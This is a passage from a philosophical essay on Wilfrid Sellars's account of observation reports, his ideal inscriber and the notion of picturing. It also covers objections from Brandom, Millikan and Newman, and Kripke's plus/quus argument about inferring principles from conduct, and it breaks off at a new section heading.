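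It is unclear what the photocell's word would be about. If a white shirt hangs under a green lamp and the loudspeaker plays "green", we could say that the photocell got the colour of the shirt wrong or the colour of the light right, and nothing in its behaviour favours either description. But if a woman says "green", then notices the lamp and adds "no, it's a white shirt in a green light", she must have been talking about the shirt. We can tell because she infers something about the shirt from the lamp, so even with observation, the evidence of what her report was about comes partly from her inferences.

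Sellars set two conditions that a report must meet to express knowledge. The first is that it must have authority, meaning that we can infer from someone's saying "this is green" that something green is there. The photocell can meet this condition, which is why it is useful.

The second condition, which Sellars called the decisive one, is that the person making the report must recognise its authority. She has to know that her saying "this is green" in standard conditions is a sign of something green. To know this she needs the concept of green, the concept of saying "this is green" and some concept of the conditions in which people can rely on their eyes. Sellars rejects the "thermometer view" of observation, which the British philosopher H. H. Price had criticised, because a thermometer has none of these concepts.

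People often show that they meet the second condition without mentioning it. A customer in a dim shop carries a jumper to the door before deciding what colour it is. She trusts her colour judgements less under a yellow street lamp, and she gives little weight to what her colour-blind brother says about the jumper's colour. The photocell plays "green" under any lamp that sets it off. A photocell built to switch itself off in bad light would make fewer mistakes, but we would still have to ask whether it recognised its own authority or merely had a second reliable response.

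The second condition implies that nobody can know just one thing by observation, a consequence Sellars welcomed. To know that a leaf is green, a person must also know a general fact about how reports correspond to colours. Traditional empiricists thought instead that people first observe particular facts, each of which they can know on its own, and arrive at general facts afterwards.

This seems to lead to a regress. Jones can know that his reports are reliable only if he has evidence from earlier observations. Those would count as knowledge only if he already knew then that his reports were reliable, and so on back to infancy. Sellars answered that Jones needs to know *now* that certain things happened, but need not have known them when they happened. A woman may remember a tall man who held a door for her in 1990 and realise years later that he was the man she married. She now knows that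 her husband held the door, although she did not know it in 1990. Similarly, the adult Jones can count the leaf he called "green" at the age of two among his successes, although at two he said the right word without knowing that the leaf was green.

The reply works well for any one episode but is less convincing for all of them together, because the knowledge that Jones now uses to reinterpret his childhood also depends on reports. Sellars thought that a person acquires the habits piecemeal, over years, but in an important sense has none of the concepts of observable properties until she has them all. On that view, no single report had to count as knowledge before any of the others could.

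A three-year-old who sorts green bricks from red ones and names the colours has probably never thought about whether her utterances are reliable. By Sellars's conditions, she therefore does not yet know by looking that a brick is green, which most parents would find hard to accept. Sellars was setting conditions on knowledge, which requires more than belief, but this only slightly weakens the objection, because he also denied that responding to green things with "this is green" is enough for having the concept. If she lacks the concept, she cannot have the belief either. He could reply that she has part of the concept and will have more of it when she starts taking bricks to the window to check their colour in daylight.

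Brandom drops the requirement that the reporter know she is reliable, provided somebody else can vouch for her. Suppose a receptionist at a vet's surgery thinks she is only guessing which dogs will bite, but the vet has quietly kept count and found that she was right about 45 dogs out of 50. On Brandom's view, the vet's count can give authority to her next remark about a dog, whereas for Sellars that remark will not express knowledge until she learns about the count. Her conduct gives some support to Sellars. While she believes she is guessing, she says "I wouldn't be surprised if he bit" and still puts her hand out, but once the vet tells her about the count she is likely to fetch a muzzle.

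John McDowell, another philosopher whom Sellars influenced, objects from the other side. On his view, when all goes well, seeing an apple makes the apple itself present to a person, which gives her a conclusive reason to believe that it is there. She needs no background argument that she is reliable. McDowell once thought that Sellars agreed, and has written of his "disappointment" on concluding that Sellars did not. O'Shea sides with Sellars but allows that Sellars's remarks are in tension. In a discussion in the early 1970s, Sellars said that he was arguing "in effect" that all justification is inferential, but in the lectures he called that idea most implausible if it means that all justification follows the usual patterns of inference. The dispute will rarely affect what an observer concludes about a normal adult, who can both see the apple and explain why people should trust her eyes.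 It matters more for toddlers and animals, which can see the apple but cannot give that explanation.

### From statement to situation

A man hears the telephone, says "I'll answer it" and crosses the room. O'Shea uses a case like this to show that the transition from intention to action is not an inference either, because it ends in behaviour rather than a conclusion. The regularity reflects the connection between "I shall" and doing, which Sellars thought every child has to learn.

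A statement that regularly precedes an action may still be only a prediction. A student who says "I'm going to fall asleep in this lecture" and does so every Thursday is not carrying out a plan. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) illustrates the difference with a man who goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if both include butter and the man bought margarine, his mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in what he wrote down.

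An observer can also misread the order of events. A man on a sofa may say "right, I'll make some tea" when he is already halfway to his feet. If he often does this, his words will reliably accompany his tea-making, but he may only be reporting a decision he has already begun to carry out.

Sellars mentioned statement-situation regularities in "Truth and 'Correspondence'" but did not pursue them. His subject there was factual truth, and his ideal inscriber, whose work combines the other two kinds of regularity, only has to observe, infer and write. Koons and Sachs think action is much more important to the theory than this suggests. Their puzzle starts from Sellars's comparison between a system of factual statements and a map. A map shows that Chicago is north of Urbana, but it contains no words for going forward or turning right. Maps are meant to guide people, and Koons and Sachs wonder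 how something purely descriptive could do that.

Part of their answer concerns how symbols come to match things. Suppose there is a row of ten objects and a row of ten marks, with nothing connecting the two. There are 3,628,800 ways to pair them. A person might naturally pair the first object with the first mark and the second with the second, but nothing in the rows gives a reason to prefer that pairing. Sellars's robot gets a definite pairing from what it does. It moves about, prints a mark when it detects a thing, scans the marks already on its tape and, when it prints "I shall now do A", does A. Sellars wrote that the patterns on the tape are a map only because of these workings.

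This shows that marks need causal connections with things, but not that those connections have to run through action, because observation supplies some too. If leaves regularly cause a person to say "leaf", that goes a long way towards pairing the word with leaves. But observation doesn't settle whether the photocell's word concerned the shirt or the light. Action can help with that. Suppose an animal is in a certain internal state when it sees a bush. The state could be a response to the berries or to the light coming off them, but it sends the animal across the clearing to eat the berries.

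Koons and Sachs also argue that action pushes people to correct their maps. A driver called Isabella has a mental map on which Chicago lies south of Urbana. She drives south and does not arrive in Chicago. Because she wants to get there, she has a practical reason to revise the map, and drivers who never revised theirs would keep getting lost. The argument is persuasive about Isabella, but a failed prediction can expose an error without action. A passenger who slept through the drive would be just as surprised to wake up in southern Illinois, and astronomers have corrected their maps of the planets for centuries without acting on the planets. When people do act on a map, its errors get in the way of their goals, and they can often choose which part of the map to test.

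Koons and Sachs's last argument is about what a creature takes a thing to *be*. A prairie dog gives a particular call when a predator approaches, and the prairie dogs that hear it run for cover. They think this running is the reason to say that the call represents a predator *as* a threat. A mere correlation between the call and predators, like that between rust and damp, would give no reason to say so. Koons and Sachs hold that an animal can go from "predator near" to flight without an intermediate step such as "one ought to flee from predators", which it could hardly formulate.

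Koons and Sachs extend this to people, where they disagree with Sellars. Sellars treated the step from "I am in such-and-such circumstances" to "I shall do A" as an abbreviated argument whose missing premise is a general moral principle. They reply that he rejected this treatment of the step from "dog" to "mammal" and should have rejected it here too. In their example, Isabella comes to a place with a cool lake, a fine view, a shady tree, some wild orchids and a hippopotamus charging at her. She notices the hippopotamus and leaps across a ditch. It is hard to believe that she consulted a premise about hippopotamuses before leaping.

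An observer can conclude less from Isabella's leap, though, than from an inference. She jumps because she sees a hippopotamus and wants to stay alive. A wildlife photographer who cared more about the picture might see the same animal, believe the same things about its intentions and stand still. We can't work out what someone believes from the leap alone unless we already know roughly what she wants, and vice versa. Observers often guess correctly because nearly everybody wants to avoid a charging hippopotamus. They do much worse with things people want to different degrees, such as promotion or a tidy house.

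A reasoner whose only regularities were of the statement-statement kind would have nothing connecting any of its words to the things they describe. Even a woman blind from birth has colour words that are connected to coloured things, through what other people see and tell her. She knows that scarlet is a kind of red, that nothing is red and green all over and that ripe tomatoes are red, and nobody would deny that she has beliefs about colours. But she also hears people describe what they see, and she acts on what they tell her when she picks a red tie for her husband by asking the shop assistant.

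In an early paper that O'Shea cites, Sellars held that inferences completely determine a descriptive word's "conceptual status", but that "red" would not have its full meaning unless people in general also applied it to red objects. By that standard, the reasoner with inferences alone would have the concepts only in a thin sense, much as someone could know every rule for moving a bishop without having a board. The table shows what each kind of regularity supports by itself and what this reasoner would lack.

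| Kind of regularity | What it supports on its own | What a reasoner with only statement-statement regularities would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Statement-statement | That the speaker goes from one statement to another in a settled way. She may be inferring, or she may be reciting. | Nothing of this kind, though it could be consistent in everything it concluded and wrong about all of it. |
| Situation-statement | That the speaker's words are a reliable sign of something around her. A parrot's or a photocell's may be too. | Any way for a change in its surroundings to change what it states. |
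| Statement-situation | That the speaker's words are a reliable sign of what she will do. She may be carrying out an intention or predicting her own behaviour. | Any way for its conclusions to make a difference to what it does, beyond leading to further statements. |

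## The ideal inscriber and what a complete record would show

People say aloud so little of what they notice and conclude that an observer who listens to them misses most of it. In "Truth and 'Correspondence'", Sellars imagined an ideal inscriber who "speaks" by writing statements in wax and can write at unlimited speed. He writes down everything he observes and every conclusion he draws.

The inscriber is the reasoner in this thought experiment, as the woman at the window was earlier. The reader is a different person, who later picks up the wax and tries to work out what he believed or which principles he espoused. She may have only the wax, or she may also know what happened in the places the inscriptions are about.

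The inscriber's reports begin as remarks like "green here now". The reader could not use such a remark once it was in the wax, because she wouldn't know where "here" was or when "now" was. So he gives each report a place and a time, as in "green at place A at beat 1", where a beat is a short unit of time. He writes an inference as a pair of inscriptions, such as "lightning at A at beat 1" with "thunder at A at beat 4" next to it.

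As the wax fills, it holds inscriptions for more and more places and times, and Sellars called the result a projection of the world. A map-maker projects the globe onto paper by a method that gives each point on the globe a point on the sheet. The inscriber's regular ways of observing and inferring similarly relate events to inscriptions. Places that share a colour get inscriptions that share a word, and the times in the inscriptions follow the order of the events, though the inscriptions don't have to look like the events.

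Sellars denied that the word "green" corresponds to a further object, greenness. In "Naming and Saying", another essay of 1962, he imagined a language called Jumblese, which has names but no predicates. Its speakers say that a thing is green by writing its name in one style of lettering, and that it is red by writing the name in another. Only the names correspond to things. The fact that a name is written in a certain style corresponds to a fact about the thing. Sellars thought that English does the same with an extra word, putting "green" next to the name instead of changing the lettering.

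The inscriber's unlimited speed helps with principles that permit an inference without requiring it, since people often don't bother to make such inferences. If writing takes him no time or effort, and he writes every conclusion he thinks he is entitled to, the wax will show the inferences he thinks he may make as regularly as those he thinks he must make. But logic also entitles him to go from "green at A" to "green at A or red at B", "green at A or red at C" and so on without end, and the reader would have to search for the conclusion about thunder among all these disjunctions. It is better to let him infer only from one simple statement about a place and time to another.

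### Five right entries out of six

Suppose the inscriber is watching three places, A, B and C, and sees green at all of them at beat 1. He espouses the principle that one ought to infer "red" at a place from "green" at the same place one beat earlier. He therefore writes beside each report that the place is red at beat 2. A screen then comes down, so he never sees beat 2. A and B turn red, but C turns blue.

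| Place | He observes and writes, for beat 1 | Actual colour at beat 1 | He infers and writes, for beat 2 | Actual colour at beat 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | green | green | red | red |
| B | green | green | red | red |
| C | green | green | red | blue |

The wax records three places over two beats, and five of its six inscriptions are right, with the one error at C. The statement-statement regularity still holds without exception, because he wrote "red" after "green" all three times. A reader who wants to know how he reasons therefore sees the same pattern at C as at A and B.

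C is the most useful of the three because it can reassure a reader who suspects that the inscriber peeped round the screen. A man who peeped would also have written "red" at A and B, but he would have written "blue" at C.

A second inscriber has no principle about how colours follow one another, and no screen blocks his view. He writes "green" three times at beat 1, and "red", "red" and "blue" at beat 2. All six inscriptions are right, but he has not inferred anything, so a perfect picture does not require the principle. Someone with the principle can also produce a poor picture. If all three places had turned blue, the first inscriber would have been right only three times in six, although the inferential regularity would still have been perfect.

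The first inscriber's screen might also lift in time for him to see the blue at C. He would then have both "red at C at beat 2" and "blue at C at beat 2" in the wax, and the reader could learn more about his principle from what he did next than from the three original pairs. He might strike out "red" and go on inferring red from green everywhere else, or he might stop making the inference at C, or stop making it altogether. Three pairs are very few in any case, and they would also fit a man who expects everything to be red at beat 2 whatever its colour at beat 1.

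### Whether "correct projection" brings back the "ought"

We need a method of projection to call the inscription at C wrong and the other five right. Such a method looks like a set of rules about which inscription *ought* to go with which event. Sellars had to describe picturing without words like "ought", so critics can fairly ask whether he has used them here.

He replied with his axiom that espoused principles show in performance. The inscriber does espouse principles of correctness, such as that one ought to write "green at A at beat 1" if one sees green there then. Because the inscriber espouses this principle, he generally follows it, and this is an ordinary regularity, like ice melting in the sun. Each principle of correctness he espouses has a matching regularity. The principles explain why the regularities exist, but the projection consists of the regularities, so we can describe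 it entirely by listing them, without mentioning the principles.

This does answer the objection that there is no factual relation to find. A visitor who studied the wax and the three places without knowing that the marks are statements could still find that one mark nearly always follows green light from a place, and that another goes with red light. She could even find the flaw at C, where the light was blue but the mark was the kind that goes with red.

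This would not mean she had found a *mistake*, because an exception to a pattern can be an improvement, as when a pianist who always plays a wrong note in the eighth bar finally plays the right one. Sellars seems to have accepted this. Sachs (2018), in *In Defense of Picturing*, quotes a passage from *Science and Metaphysics* in which Sellars allows that a robot might bring its pictures about "mechanically". When we think of pictures as correct or incorrect, however, we think of the regularities as subject, directly or indirectly, to rules of criticism. On this view, the relation between wax and world is factual, and people who have rules for judging such things add the verdict that it is good or bad. The verdict cannot then be derived from the facts alone, and Sellars did not promise that it could be.

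The reply does not address a further difficulty raised by the grid. Two of the inscriber's principles concern the word "red". He thinks one ought to write "red" of what one sees to be red, and ought to infer "red" from "green" at the previous beat. Each principle is reflected in a regularity. If the method of projection included every regularity that reflects one of his principles, the inscription at C would be as correct as the one at A, since he reached both in the way he thinks one should. To count C as a flaw, we have to let observation determine what "red" corresponds to and then judge his inferences by that. This is reasonable for colours, but it is less clear what to do about a word like "magnetic", which people mostly apply by inference from what a piece of metal does. The axiom provides a regularity for each principle but does not distinguish the regularities that make up the method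 of projection from those that merely use it.

A human inscriber would make matters worse, because some of his errors would be regular too. He might write "green" of every white shirt he sees under a green lamp. The clause "other things being equal" is supposed to exclude such cases, and it can do so in factual terms if he crosses the word out whenever he sees the shirt in daylight. If he never sees the shirt in daylight, it is hard to tell whether the lamp has interfered with the projection or is part of it without already knowing what he means by "green".

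### The wandering robot

Sellars had introduced picturing two years earlier in "Being and Being Known", the essay with the robot that prints on a tape. Its subject is how a mind relates to what it knows. As Sachs reconstructs it, followers of Thomas Aquinas held that the senses are directed at particular things and the intellect at universals, such as greenness, which it abstracts from what the senses present. Descartes and many later philosophers gave both jobs to a single immaterial power. Sellars replaced this choice with a distinction between signifying and picturing. What a thought signifies depends on its role among other thoughts. A thinker's states picture things in its surroundings when those things cause the states to resemble them in structure. He believed that philosophers who confused the two credited the intellect with a special, immaterial way of taking in the natures of things.

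The robot sends out high-frequency radiation as it moves about, and uses the reflections to register the layout of its surroundings and its own body. It draws both deductive and inductive conclusions, and applies its wired-in resolutions to its circumstances. It gradually achieves "an ever more adequate adjustment to its environment". Sellars remarked that if we let ourselves describe the robot in human terms, we would say that it knew more and more facts about the world.

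Sachs thinks a very simple system could do this much. It needs only to detect a feature of the environment, change its own state in response and behave differently because of the change. He concludes that how accurately the robot's states map its surroundings helps explain how well it gets around. That seems right, since a robot with an out-of-date tape would keep walking into a newly added wardrobe. He also concludes that people can't discover how their own minds work by reflecting on their thoughts, because the robot behaves intelligently without anything that seems to resemble a thought being *about* something. This conclusion is less secure, because someone who watched the robot print "wall ahead" and turn left might well say that the entry was about the wall, and Sellars did not show that she would be wrong.

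For attributing principles, the important feature of the robot is that its builders wired it. With the right wiring, its tape could match the first inscriber's wax line for line, with "green" and "red" for each of the three places. Its inferential regularity would be perfect, and we wouldn't have to suppose that it took anything to be correct. In the inscriber's case, Sellars went from espoused principles to regularities, and from those to a picture. The robot's case starts with regularities that come from wiring. To show that the robot also espoused the principle about green and red, we would need evidence that isn't on the tape, perhaps about what it does when a person disputes an entry.

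Sachs's *A cybernetic theory of persons* gives a fuller account of the machinery and connects the robot with the work of Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener was interested in causal loops, such as when a thermostat turns on the heating, the room warms up, and the warmth causes the thermostat to turn the heating off. Sachs interprets picturing as cycles of this kind, in which the robot's states guide its movements and the results of those movements change its states.

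If he is right, a reader could not recognise a picture from the inscriptions alone, however many there were. She would have to see them change as the robot moved and see the robot move differently as they changed. The ideal inscriber has no such loop, because he only observes, infers and writes. Sellars wrote in 1979 that something is a map essentially because of its place in practical reasoning about getting around. That description fits the robot better than the inscriber. Koons and Sachs brought action into the theory to address the same problem.

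### Statements that are not part of the picture

Picturing applies only to elementary factual statements, which say that a particular thing has some quality or stands in some relation to another, such as "blue at C at beat 2". "Not red at C at beat 2" is also true, but C is simply blue, and nothing there matches the "not". Nothing there matches the "or" in "red or blue at C" either, and "green places turn red" covers places the inscriber has never seen. Statements like these depend on the world through elementary ones. For example, "not red at C" is true because a picture with "red" at C would be a bad one.

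Moral and mathematical statements have no place in the picture. Shapiro finds a very similar position in the British philosopher Crispin Wright's work from thirty years later. Wright held that when we do well in certain kinds of discourse, our beliefs and statements "map" states of affairs that we respond to. He did not think we must say the same of discourse about what is funny.

The picture also leaves out the inscriber's principle about green and red. The principle permits and requires a step, and a step is not a colour that a place has at a time. He could write "whatever is green at one beat is red at the next", but that is a general statement, and like the tortoise he could accept it without ever drawing a conclusion from it. The principle shows only in how he pairs his inscriptions. A reader who treated the wax only as a map and checked each entry against the places would learn how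 accurate the inscriber was but would not notice the principle.

She would learn even less about his conduct. He may think that people ought to keep their promises, but a record of colours at places gives no sign of it. That principle would show in what he did after saying "I'll come on Tuesday". Even a complete record of his observations and inferences about colours therefore covers only a small part of what he takes to be correct.

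### Structure is cheap

Sellars took the idea of a picture from Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, in which a statement pictures a state of affairs by sharing its structure. But almost anything can share a structure with almost anything else. The Cambridge mathematician M. H. A. Newman gave the classic argument for this in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world.

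Newman's argument needs no more than pairing. Take a set of objects *X* with some relation *R* among them, and another set *Y* with the same number of members. Let *f* be any pairing that gives each member of *X* its own partner in *Y*. Then define a relation *S* on *Y* as follows:

*S* holds between *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) exactly when *R* holds between *a* and *b*.

*Y* with *S* now has the same structure as *X* with *R*. The members of *Y* can be anything. For example, six teaspoons can share the structure of six people if *R* is "is married to" and *S* is whatever relation the pairing produces among the teaspoons. So if we know only that two sets share *some* structure, we know little more than that they are the same size.

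The same freedom would make the score on the grid meaningless. A generous reader could choose a key in which "red" stands for red at A and B but for blue at C, which would give the first inscriber six out of six. An unfriendly reader could choose a key that made the second inscriber wrong everywhere. If readers may choose the key after seeing the colours, any record can count as a picture of any grid, and we learn nothing about a record by calling it a picture.

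Sellars had a reply, because he required the pictured objects to cause the picture. Suppose the wax also contains 1,000 earlier reports in which the inscriber wrote "red" just after looking at a place, and the place was red 990 times and never blue. The reader can learn from those reports what "red" goes with before she looks at C, so she can't then change the key to make him correct. By this standard, the first inscriber scores five out of six. Moss on a garden wall might happen to match the street plan of Leeds, but it isn't a picture of Leeds, because Leeds had no part in producing it. The requirement also rules out the teaspoons as a picture, because nobody's marriage affected the drawer.

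More than one candidate remains, however. When the inscriber writes "red", the causes include a red surface, the light that came off it and the activity in his retina. All of them regularly precede the word. Action can sometimes decide between such causes, as it did for the animal that crossed a clearing to eat berries, but the ideal inscriber never acts on what he writes. He could still step to one side or switch on a lamp to check a colour. If he kept writing "red" when the light changed, but changed the word when somebody painted the surface, that would favour the surface over the light and the retinal activity.

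### Does picturing add anything to inferential role?

Rorty and Brandom took up Sellars's account of meaning but rejected picturing. Rorty's general objection to correspondence was that nobody can compare a statement with the bare world to see whether they match. When the reader checks the inscription at C, she looks at C, says "blue", and compares her statement with the inscriber's. A theory of inferential roles can already accommodate her observation report and explain why "red" and "blue" exclude each other. It isn't obvious what a further relation between wax and world would add.

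Sachs answers that such a theory can't provide what he calls cognitive friction, the constraint that the world puts on thought. He cites Sellars's remark that a change in our concepts does not by itself alter the things we respond to. Rules of inference do constrain us, since nobody can consistently accept both "red at C" and "blue at C". But Sachs points out that incompatibility concerns what is possible without settling what is actual. A reader with only the rules could strike out either inscription and be left with a consistent record.

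Brandom can reply that his account already includes observation, since people's reliable responses to their surroundings are part of the practice that gives their words meaning. The reader strikes out "red" because she saw the place and the inscriber had only inferred its colour. The blue at C made a difference by causing her to say "blue", and she didn't need the notion of a projection to correct the entry. This seems to be enough for a single disputed entry. Picturing would then be a name for many regularities between situations and statements, taken together.

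The idea of picturing is more useful when two reasoners have different concepts. Suppose a third inscriber has only two colour words, "warm" for red and "cool" for green and blue. He watches the same places through both beats and writes "cool" three times in the first, then "warm", "warm" and "cool" in the second. All six entries are true, as the second inscriber's were. But C changed from green to blue, and he wrote "cool" for it both times, so his record doesn't show the change. Sellars held that pictures, unlike truths, can be more or less adequate, and the second inscriber's picture is more adequate than the third's.

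Inferential role alone doesn't give that result. "Cool" has its role in a system with one other colour word, "green" has its role in a richer system, and each system may work perfectly well by its own rules. Sellars cared about such comparisons because he thought science replaces whole systems of concepts with better ones. To say that a new system is better, and not just different, he wanted a relation that both systems have to the same world. Someone trying to find out whether a particular man infers red from green will seldom need such a relation.

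Sachs goes further and takes picturing to be a theory of how animals represent their surroundings without language. He finds this idea developed by the philosopher Paul Churchland, who argued that sentences are not the basic units of thought. Churchland held that infants learn in a perfectly rational way before they have any language, and that their intellectual development does not differ in kind from an adult's. He also argued that animals thought with more or less useful maps long before there were true or false sentences. He proposed studying "epistemic engines" in general, systems that use the energy reaching their senses to build better and better models of the regularities around them. Sachs leaves open how well the claim about infants and adults holds up against current developmental psychology.

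If picturing belongs to the nervous system, the picture would be in the inscriber's head, and his inscriptions in the wax would be some of its effects. This fits Sellars's 1960 suggestion that patterns in the brain picture the world, but it fits the inscriber thought experiment much less well, because there the statements themselves picture the world. Sachs admits that his account separates picturing from signifying more than Sellars intended.

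### What could fix the method of projection

Brandom's more damaging objection is that regularities alone can't determine a method of projection. The first inscriber's behaviour fits the regularity that he writes "red" of red places, with an exception at C. It also fits the regularity that he writes "red" of places that are red or were green one beat before, with no exception. Neither description uses the word "ought". To choose the first and call C an error, we have to say how he was supposed to use the word, which is a normative claim.

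Sellars could answer that he began with an inscriber who espouses certain principles, and never tried to extract the method from the regularities. The principles determine which regularities matter, and once we have the right regularities, we can describe them in purely factual terms. This answer protects his claim that picturing is a factual relation, but it doesn't help the reader, who starts with the regularities and doesn't know which principles lie behind them.

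The American philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan, who studied with Sellars and defended picturing against his other followers, looked for the method in the history of the marks. She set out the theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and honeybees are her best-known example. A forager that has found nectar dances in the hive. The angle of the dance varies with the direction of the nectar and its duration with the distance, and the bees that follow the dance fly to the place it indicates. Any number of rules would pair dances with places. For Millikan, the right rule is the one that helps explain past success. When nectar was where that rule put it, the bees found food, and so dancing and following survived. A dance that sends bees to a place without nectar is therefore wrong, even if a drought has made most of this year's dances wrong.

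This gives a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on anyone judging anything to be correct. Her critics doubt that history always determines a single rule. The dances helped past bees by leading them to nectar, but also by leading them to sugar and to calories, and each description explains the dance's survival equally well. These differences may not matter much in practice, since the bees reach the same meadow under every description.

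On Millikan's theory, an inscriber who appears from nowhere with a stylus and a sheet of wax has no method of projection yet, but he would acquire one if people came to depend on him. Suppose that ripe fruit is red, that fruit growers consult the wax to decide which plots to pick, and that they keep him on because they usually come home with full baskets. He has kept his job because "red" has corresponded to red plots, not because it has corresponded to plots that were green a beat earlier and are now blue, where the growers find nothing worth picking. The inscription at C is therefore an error, which a reader could discover by studying the growers but not from the wax.

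Luz Christopher Seiberth's defence of picturing in *Intentionality in Sellars* (2022) starts from Kant instead of biology. Sellars held that meaning, reference and truth are all matters of role. If there were nothing more to thought than these, our thoughts would connect only with other thoughts. Yet we know things that we did not make and that don't depend on our knowing them. Seiberth argues that some real relation must therefore hold between our system of thoughts and the world, and he takes picturing to be that relation.

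Seiberth starts from knowledge we have and infers what must be true for us to have it. If his argument succeeds, picturing is a condition of having any knowledge of the world, and Rorty and Brandom can't drop it and keep the rest of Sellars. They will probably reply that causal contact through observation already meets the condition, without anything map-like. A reader convinced by Seiberth would know that the inscriber's words had some method of projection, but would still have to find out whether "red" was supposed to cover the blue at C.

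## Inferring the principle from the behaviour

Sellars reasoned from an inscriber's principles to the contents of the wax, but anyone who starts with the wax, or with a person's conduct, has to infer the principles from it.

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a junior doctor thinks one ought to wash one's hands before touching a patient. If the doctor goes from bed to bed without washing, though the basins work and nothing else interferes, Sellars's axiom implies that she doesn't think so.

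If she washes every time, it does not follow that she espouses the principle. The axiom lets the observer infer the behaviour from the principle, but inferring the principle from the behaviour is a mistake that logicians call affirming the consequent. Someone would make the same mistake by concluding that a herring is a whale because all whales live in the sea and so do herrings.

In practice the contrast is less sharp, because the observer can rarely rule out every excuse for a failure to wash. The doctor may have just washed in the corridor, for example. A failure therefore usually makes it less likely that the doctor holds the principle, but doesn't rule it out. Regular washing can be evidence that the doctor holds it, though not proof, and the strength of that evidence depends on what else could have caused the washing.

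After the doctor has seen 300 patients and washed her hands 300 times, several explanations still fit her behaviour. She may wash out of habit whenever she passes a basin, since there is one by every bed. She may be imitating the consultant, or responding to pressure from the ward sister, who reports anyone who forgets. Or she may espouse another principle, such as that one ought to follow hospital policy, whatever it is, or that one ought to get the last patient's germs off one's own skin.

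Some of these explanations can be true together. Most people who think they ought to wash learned to do it by copying others while being watched, and now do it without thinking. Proof that the doctor washes out of habit therefore doesn't rule out that she also thinks she ought to.

Even recording 300 washes means assuming why the doctor made those movements. The American philosopher Ned Block points out that the same movements might be throwing if they had one mental cause and a dance to get ants off if they had another. Similarly, the doctor could have been cooling a burn under the tap rather than washing.

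### Plus and quus

An observer may be sure that someone is acting on a principle without knowing which one. Saul Kripke gave this problem its most extreme form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), with an argument drawn from Wittgenstein's later work.

Suppose a woman has added many pairs of numbers, all of them smaller than 57. Somebody now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5. He claims that until now she has used "plus" to mean a different function, quus:

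*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Both functions give 22 for 12 and 10, and 110 for 55 and 55. Every answer she has given fits both. If she meant quus all along and wants to keep using the word the same way, the answer to the new question is 5.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, trusts the speaker's memory, and lets her cite anything she has ever done or thought. He asks which of those facts made it true that she meant plus. Kripke thought the sceptic's hypothesis was wild and no doubt false, but if it is false, some fact about her must make it false.

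She could reply that she learned a method instead of learning sums one at a time. For example, she could count out heaps of 68 and 57 marbles, push them together and count them all. The sceptic then asks how she knows that by "count" she meant counting. She might have meant "quounting", which gives the same result except when one of the heaps has 57 or more marbles, and then gives 5. She needs a rule for applying her method, much as the tortoise needed a rule for drawing a conclusion from his premises.

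A better reply appeals to her dispositions, or what she would do in various circumstances. Before anyone asked her for 68 + 57, she was already disposed to answer 125. On this view, to mean plus is to be disposed to give the sum. Kripke's sceptic raises three objections to it.

Her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she had read them out, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic defines "skaddition" as a function that gives the sum for numbers small enough for her to add and 5 for all others. Everything she would ever do fits both addition and skaddition. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that a thing can have a disposition it will never be able to show, just as a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri although it would decay long before it got there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*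 (2022) reports Paul Boghossian's answer that the glass could arrive unchanged, but the woman might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. With a brain like that she might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say she therefore has the potential to be world champion.

People's dispositions include tendencies to make mistakes. If Smith never carries, he will answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means, then he means addition without carrying, which fits his answers perfectly, and he has made no mistake, although we want to say that he means plus and gets it wrong. Jared Warren suggests counting only what people do in normal situations, when they are sober, rested and clear-headed, and requiring that the proportion of wrong answers approach zero as the number of questions grows. This handles a tired person's slips but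 not Smith's errors, since he can fail to carry even when well rested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone who always gives the sum in normal situations might still mean another function and be wrong every time. To exclude this, the definition of "normal" would have to require that the person means plus.

The last objection is that her dispositions concern what she *will* say, whereas what she means bears on what she *should* say. Kripke writes that "the relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive".

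Some of these complaints matter more than others to an observer who only wants to find out which principle a person espouses. She can ignore skaddition, because no conduct will ever depend on it. It is a problem for philosophers who hold that conduct *makes* it the case that somebody means plus. Errors, such as those in Smith's homework, are a daily problem for her. The last complaint applies only in part. The observer has to show that the woman thinks she should say 125, not that she actually should, but a disposition to say 125 establishes neither.

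### Many regularities in one record

Brandom's point that the inscriber's record can fit several regularities applies to conduct in general, as he argued in *Making It Explicit* (1994). If a bus driver stops for waiting passengers 400 times and drives past them once, on a wet Thursday at Mill Lane, his conduct fits "he stops for waiting passengers except on wet Thursdays at Mill Lane" without exception. Any finite record fits endlessly many such descriptions, and whatever the driver does tomorrow will fit endlessly many of the descriptions that fit his record today. If his principle were simply a regularity in what he does, he could never break it, because he would always have kept some regularity.

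*Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) argues that adding what he *would* do doesn't solve the problem, because it still doesn't specify when he has violated the norm. Suppose he would drive past that stop again on the next wet Thursday. Perhaps he thinks he is allowed to, or perhaps the rain and the evening sun always hide the stop from him. His dispositions are the same in both cases, but he is making a mistake only in the second.

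Brandom looked for the missing standard in how people treat one another's conduct, for example when the passengers complain. But complaints are also conduct, and a finite record of them fits many regularities. Brandom therefore held that complaints can be correct or incorrect, so that there are "norms all the way down". Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, argues that Brandom hasn't escaped the dilemma he set out to avoid. As Kiesselbach (2012) describes it in *Constructing Commitment*, people's attitudes don't determine which norm is in force if we describe them without normative words, and the account is circular if we use such words. Kiesselbach defends Brandom by arguing that the circle need not be vicious.

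The observer at the bus stop can say outright that the driver thinks he ought to stop, because she isn't trying to explain what norms are. But she still needs a reason to credit him with that principle rather than the one about wet Thursdays.

### Reasons to prefer one principle to another

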